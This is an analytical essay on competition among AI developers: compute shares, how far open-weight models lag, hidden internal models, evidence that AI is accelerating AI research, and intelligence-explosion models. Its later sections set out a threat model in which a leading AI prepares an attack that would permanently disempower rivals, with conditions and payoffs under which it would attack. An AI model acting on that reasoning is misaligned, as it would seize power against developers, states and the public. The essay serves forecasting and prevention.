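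The labs' share of the world's computing power seems to be growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. At the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's total.

Computing power was spread fairly evenly among the five labs. A common measure of this is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each lab's share of their combined total. It would be 5 if the labs had equal shares and 1 if a single lab had everything. The best estimates in the table give 4.5, but their ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

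These estimates are almost a year old, and the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so Anthropic is probably catching up. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

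American AI companies are close rivals, but the United States as a whole is far ahead of China in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap in what Chinese companies can use may be smaller, because they can also rent chips abroad.

### Rivals with the same landlords

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Amazon and Google too. Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX, which develops its own rival models, for up to $15 billion a year. Google supplies chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its main competitors, and rents some from a third.

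Relying on a cloud company for computing power could restrain a lab that tried to seize power. The company could cut off the lab's access, or a government could order it to do so. Such an order would be harder to enforce against Google, which owns the chips its lab uses. Rankings of models don't reflect this restraint, which would weaken if a lab bought its own chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in doing.

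But shared suppliers also make the labs less independent of each other. If one cloud company supplies two labs, a technical failure, a cyberattack or a political decision can affect both at once. The supplier could also favor one lab by limiting what it supplies to the other. Counting five labs with separate models therefore overstates the number of independent actors.

### Equal models with unequal numbers of copies

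Two companies with equally good models aren't equally powerful if one can run far more copies. If OpenAI and SpaceXAI had the same model, the computing power they were using at the end of 2025 would have let OpenAI run about 2.8 copies for each one SpaceXAI ran. Open-weight models don't remove this kind of gap, because anyone can download one but few can afford to run a million copies.

More computing power can also make each copy more capable. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 at different effort settings, which determine how much work the model puts into a task. At low effort it scored 35 and cost $0.98 per task, and at maximum effort it scored 58 and cost $10.04. A customer limited to $1 per task would get results much closer to those of the best open-weight models then available, which scored 32.

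The model with the best score may also be expensive to use in large numbers. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task at its top setting, according to O’Shei, while Gemini 4 Neon cost $6.44. The same budget pays for about four times as many tasks with Neon, which scored only 4 points lower. The second-best model could therefore be more powerful for work that many agents can share, such as searching software for flaws.

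A developer can also shift its chips from serving customers to its own research and training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for each. If it stopped serving customers, it could roughly double the computing power available for research and training without buying more chips. Its customers would have trouble replacing the service they had lost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing only three- to fourfold.

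The number of copies affects how well customers and rival companies could defend themselves against a leading developer, and how many AI monitors someone can run to watch a large group of AI agents.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI estimated in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the frontier must have been advancing faster than 14 points a year.

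*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a later estimate based on a different index. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a figure from release day understates how far behind open-weight models are between releases.

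In other tests, the followers are further behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on its own set of benchmarks. Epoch AI separately compared hacking skills.

| Model | What the estimate measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to June 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
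| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General ability (Raschka) | 177 days |

All of these models except Ergo are Chinese, so the best open-weight model from an American company is about three months behind the best Chinese one. In July, CAISI similarly found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the American frontier.

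Followers tend to look weaker on new or private tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in October, the gap between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. On a new test of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the old public tests, or the new tests may cover skills at which the followers are worse. In either case, the 3-point gap understated how far Kimi trailed the leader on harder work.

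Popularity rankings are even less informative. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models. The hacking result matters more for states that might sabotage each other's projects.

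China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this is hard to interpret. On Arena in November, the highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was in 22nd place, yet its rating was also less than 3% below the leader's. Elo ratings are meaningful only as differences, so the useful figure is the 39-point gap, which implies that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

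Chinese developers offer models fairly close to those of US developers but are much further behind in the resources for running them. Besides having less computing power, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. These figures are relevant to the balance of power between states, though a state doesn't need equally capable AI to threaten a rival's data centres with missiles.

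Followers that lag by some months can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out how to attack flaws in the browser by studying security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received. An open-weight model can therefore be too weak to hold back the leading company but strong enough to be used to harm people whose software is out of date.

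### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every score so far comes from a model that outsiders could test, but companies use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that before release, the new models helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also ran on an unreleased model.

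Some outsiders get access to models before release. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a company called PSI used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing. This shows that the model was very capable, but it's weak evidence of a large hidden lead, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only days later, and that may have been the same model.

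Google first offered both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users. Anthropic goes further by offering its best model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos, which is the same underlying model. Two Anthropic customers using the same top-ranked model can therefore have very different abilities to find flaws in software.

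A short delay before release can hide a lead as large as the one that made news in November. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day. One has just finished its model, while the other finished four months ago and has kept improving it in private. If that improvement continued at 14 points a year, the second company's internal model is now almost 5 points better than either public one.

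The same delay lengthens the followers' lag. If the leading company had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level two months before releasing a model that good, the true lag on 3 December would have been about five months instead of three. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but nobody has published the dates needed to calculate the difference.

Hidden models affect the balance between companies and states most directly, because a rival can't respond to a lead it doesn't know about. They also affect the use of AIs to check other AIs. An outside auditor whose checker is as good as the best public model may still be unable to follow what an internal model does. Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic may be able to see how large the gap between public and internal models is.

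### Are people keeping up?

None of these measures compares AI with people. If every company's best model improved by the same amount, the gaps between those models would stay the same, but people would have less to offer AI in trade and would find it harder to oversee.

In Hong's study, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had taken 30 hours to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. People therefore still have an advantage in some ordinary office work, while AI is far ahead in some very difficult technical work. Goldstein expected this mixture to make the outcome of a conflict hard to predict.

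The measures are also of limited use for judging the balance of power between citizens and their rulers. Open-weight models help citizens somewhat, since no government or company can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a journalist or an opposition party could use one to check officials' claims. But citizens' leverage depends mainly on whether the state still needs them, and it could stop needing them even if every household had a model as good as the government's.

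## What could turn a small lead into dominance?

The best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at most a few months apart, and so far no company has used a lead that short to dominate the others. If AI progress speeds up, a lead of a few months could matter much more, because the leader would make more progress in that time.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. If a follower gets to each level a fixed time after the leader, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

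2<sup>lead time / doubling time</sup>

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3.4 hours |
| Half a month | 64 times | 25 minutes |

Task length is only a stand-in for power. Most jobs take less than 15 hours or consist of parts that do, so models with horizons of 15 and 27 hours might be about equally useful for them. A factor of 64 would surely matter more, but nobody knows how to convert it into a chance of winning a conflict. The time horizon also mainly reflects software tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. One company's models could therefore be far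 better at programming than another's while both companies still depend on people to decide what is worth doing.

The table assumes that the lead stays at three months. The lead could grow if AI speeds up the leader's research and the follower has nothing similar. If the leader worked at twice the old pace for a year while the follower stayed at the old pace, a three-month lead would grow to 15 months of progress at the old pace. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a factor of 18.

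### Attacking before anyone can defend

A leader can dominate the others only if it can use its advantage before they protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between two AIs. The first AI to become capable enough starts preparing an attack that would permanently disempower the second. The second reaches the same point later, after a lag, and starts preparing a defence. The first prevails if

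attack time < lag + defence time

The model assumes both AIs take the same time to become capable enough, so that time doesn't affect the outcome. But the defender has to make up for its lag, so it can lose even if defending takes less time than attacking.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a normal distribution. Two of their cases are below, with standard deviations in brackets. The unit could be days.

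| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.3% |

In the first case, the attack is ready on day 6, and the second AI doesn't start its defence until day 60. In the second case, the defence is ready on day 18, before the attack on day 30.

The near-certainty comes from the inputs, which are illustrations, not estimates. If the standard deviations in the second case were 6 for the lag and 12 for the attack, the first AI's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 19%. The model also assumes that a finished defence always works and that an AI without one loses everything. A country with nuclear submarines may have a defence before the race begins.

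In this model, faster AI would help the leader even if it sped up both sides equally. In the second case, the 15-day lag was harmless because the attack took 30 days. If attack and defence both become ten times as fast but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 3 days and the defence isn't ready until day 15.3, so the first AI wins.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use computer security to examine whether attack or defence is quicker. If a program has 100 flaws and each side has found one, the attacker has almost certainly found a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. The defender is safe only after finding nearly all the flaws. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides spend little, but defenders may have it when both spend a lot.

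An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It then attacks only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If it instead valued a failed attack at 45, a chance of just over 9% would be enough. Rivals can therefore discourage an attack by making failure worse for the attacker, for instance by refusing to trade with it afterwards.

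Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also find that an AI has less reason to attack, and more reason to defend itself, when it isn't sure it is ahead. Secrecy between developers could help by adding to that uncertainty, although it also stops rivals from noticing a dangerous lead. Having more rivals helps too, because an attacker has to beat all of them. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals would beat all five only about 33% of the time. That protection disappears if all five run the same vulnerable software, since one attack could then defeat them all.

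### Can better software produce still better software?

An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling times in the first table. Building chip factories takes years, so the fastest version would have to come from software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers the case where AI could do all AI research while the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

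Forethought starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

- If it takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress is slowing down.
- If it takes three papers, the two AIs need only a month and a half, and the doubling after that is quicker still.

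Software progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Forethought expresses this with *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

The value of *r* also determines what happens to a lead. Take two companies with the same computing power, one of which automates its research three months before the other. If the first doubling takes each of them a month, Forethought's formula gives the leader this advantage in software:

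| Time since the follower automated its research | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 5 times | 8 times | 15 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 8 times | 42 times |
| 2 months | 3 times | 8 times | 630 times |

The follower is three months behind in every cell. With an *r* of 0.7 it gradually catches up, and with an *r* of 1.4 it soon falls too far behind to compete. The trend in the last column can't continue for long, since the formula reaches infinity within six months. Forethought expects physical limits to slow progress eventually, but doesn't know how far above the first automated researchers those limits are.

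Epoch AI's best estimate of *r* for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. These figures provide some evidence for an explosion but don't establish that one would happen. Most of the range for image recognition is above 1, but the estimate uses the number of researchers as a measure of effort and concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the model depends on the compute needed to run one.

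Automation could still be harmful if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on AI doing AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

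Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, all the acceleration has to come from better algorithms, which must then arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for new ideas getting harder to find, and estimates, with great uncertainty, that about ten times the labour is needed. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve times.

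Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. A rival without strong AI of its own therefore couldn't keep up by recruiting more researchers, but one with a model nearly as good could probably speed up by nearly as much.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the study implies about a three-stage feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than expected, the second slightly stronger and the third a bit stronger. Davidson therefore thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before, but that it "could still go either way."

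In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

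The evidence for acceleration has some serious gaps. Anthropic redacted much of what METR relied on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. METR also found that AI working without people can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

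The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Research also takes judgement that is much harder to check. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that one kind of judgement, knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, improves slowly. This moves the model's date for AI surpassing top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. Much of the disagreement about timing could therefore be about this one skill, which nobody measures well.

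In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Experiments and training still take time

Automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas and time to train new models. Suppose each new model takes three months of research and three months of training. AI that does the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 6 months to 3.3, so new models would arrive less than twice as often.

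Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If training becomes three times as efficient, a company can finish a three-month run in one month, but it then gives up the better model it could have trained in the full three months.

METR's results only partly settle this. Davidson points out that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But a doubling is too small to test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

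Some algorithms also work well only in very large training runs. If part of their past benefit came from growing computing power, estimates of *r* are too high for a world where computing power is fixed. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but thinks the effect is probably small, because companies measure their progress over short periods.

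Davidson's illustration makes the effect look larger than that. In it, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025. The old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power as the new ones to match that model. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms save only a factor of 2.5. That is 1.3 doublings instead of 1.7, which would lower an *r* of 1.4 to about 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 at which an explosion is possible. Davidson made up the numbers, so they show how sensitive the conclusion is but not whether the true *r* is above 1.

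A shortage of computing power would slow the leader without necessarily helping its rivals. If the number of experiments limits progress, the company with the most chips has an advantage because it can run the most. The race would be slower, but its outcome would depend more on who owns or can rent the hardware.

### From better AI to power over others

Even an enormous capability gap might take years to change who has power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may discover new drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years. Two of the three had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

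They also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

The argument about slow institutions is strongest for power that depends on the physical world or on other people's cooperation. A company that designs a new weapon still needs factories, test sites and people willing to use it. The argument is weaker for an AI company's own research, because the company can adopt a new model the day it finishes training, and for hacking, which doesn't require the victim to reorganise anything.

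Slow organisations can strengthen the leader's position. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, they lengthen the attack time if an attack needs new factories, and the defence time if hospitals and power companies take months to install a security fix. An attacker that works only through software benefits from the second delay without facing the first.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would keep any leader's advantage small. But this depends on companies choosing to make their models available, and an intelligence explosion would give the leader a strong reason not to.

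### Forces that widen and close the gap

Followers can catch up by reading published research, hiring the leader's staff, training on the outputs of models it sells, or stealing its work. If the leader stops publishing and keeps its best model for internal use, rivals can train only on the outputs of the older models it still sells. The leader can't stop employees from leaving with what they know, though each may know a smaller part of the work once AI does most of it.

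Theft could close a gap faster than anything else. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and possibly the model itself. A thief with fewer chips than the leader would still run fewer copies of the model, and would fall behind again unless it improved the model as quickly as the leader did.

Cheaper training does less to help weaker developers catch up than is often suggested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $900 million today would cost $100 million in two years, but the leader will have used the same savings to build something better. Cheaper training does make defences more affordable if they need only a fixed level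 of ability, such as finding the flaws in an old program.

Secrecy and internal use together widen the gap. Anthropic's redactions, for example, keep rivals from learning what METR saw. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AI work as an ordinary user does.

Money can also widen the gap, but more slowly. A company with the best model can earn more, buy more chips and train a better model. If two companies start with equal computing power, and one quadruples it each year while the other triples it, the first has about 1.8 times as much after two years. But investors also fund companies that are behind, and Google can pay for its models with money from its other businesses.

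METR finds an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is already pulling away from its rivals, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's best public model within days in November, which would be surprising if Anthropic were pulling away.

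At today's pace, the forces that close gaps seem strong enough to keep the main companies within months of one another. But most of these forces take months to work, because a rival has to hire someone, learn the method, find the chips and train a model. If doubling times fell to two weeks, the leader could be 64 times ahead of a rival that took three months to copy its work. Only theft would be fast enough to keep up, and it would not be safe to rely on theft to maintain a balance of power.

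*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends acting beforehand by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell the models they use internally has a similar purpose.

### What would show which forces are winning?

The most useful evidence would be the dates when each company's internal models first reached a given score. An evaluator could use them to track the lead in months and the gap in capability. If the gap grew while the lead stayed the same, progress would be speeding up for everyone, but if both grew, the leader would be improving faster than the others.

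Companies could also publish how much their new algorithms improve on the old ones at the old scale of training, as Davidson asks. These figures would give a better estimate of *r* than image recognition can. If *r* stayed well above 1 as AI took over more of the research, that would be a serious warning.

A change in how the leader uses its AI might be visible sooner. The leader might wait longer before releasing new models, limit what customers can do with them, or move chips from serving customers to research. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a safety problem or a shortage of chips, but all three together would be hard to explain that way.

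AI's progress on open-ended research is worth watching because many forecasts depend on it. If expert reviewers began to accept papers that AI agents wrote alone, or METR's staff began to use tests that AI designed, one of the main reasons to expect a slower takeoff would no longer hold.

One measure of the balance between attack and defence is how long AI takes to exploit a newly announced software flaw, compared with how long organisations take to install the fix. If exploiting a flaw goes from taking weeks to taking hours, while installing the fix still takes weeks, even a short lead in AI will be enough to break into most organisations.
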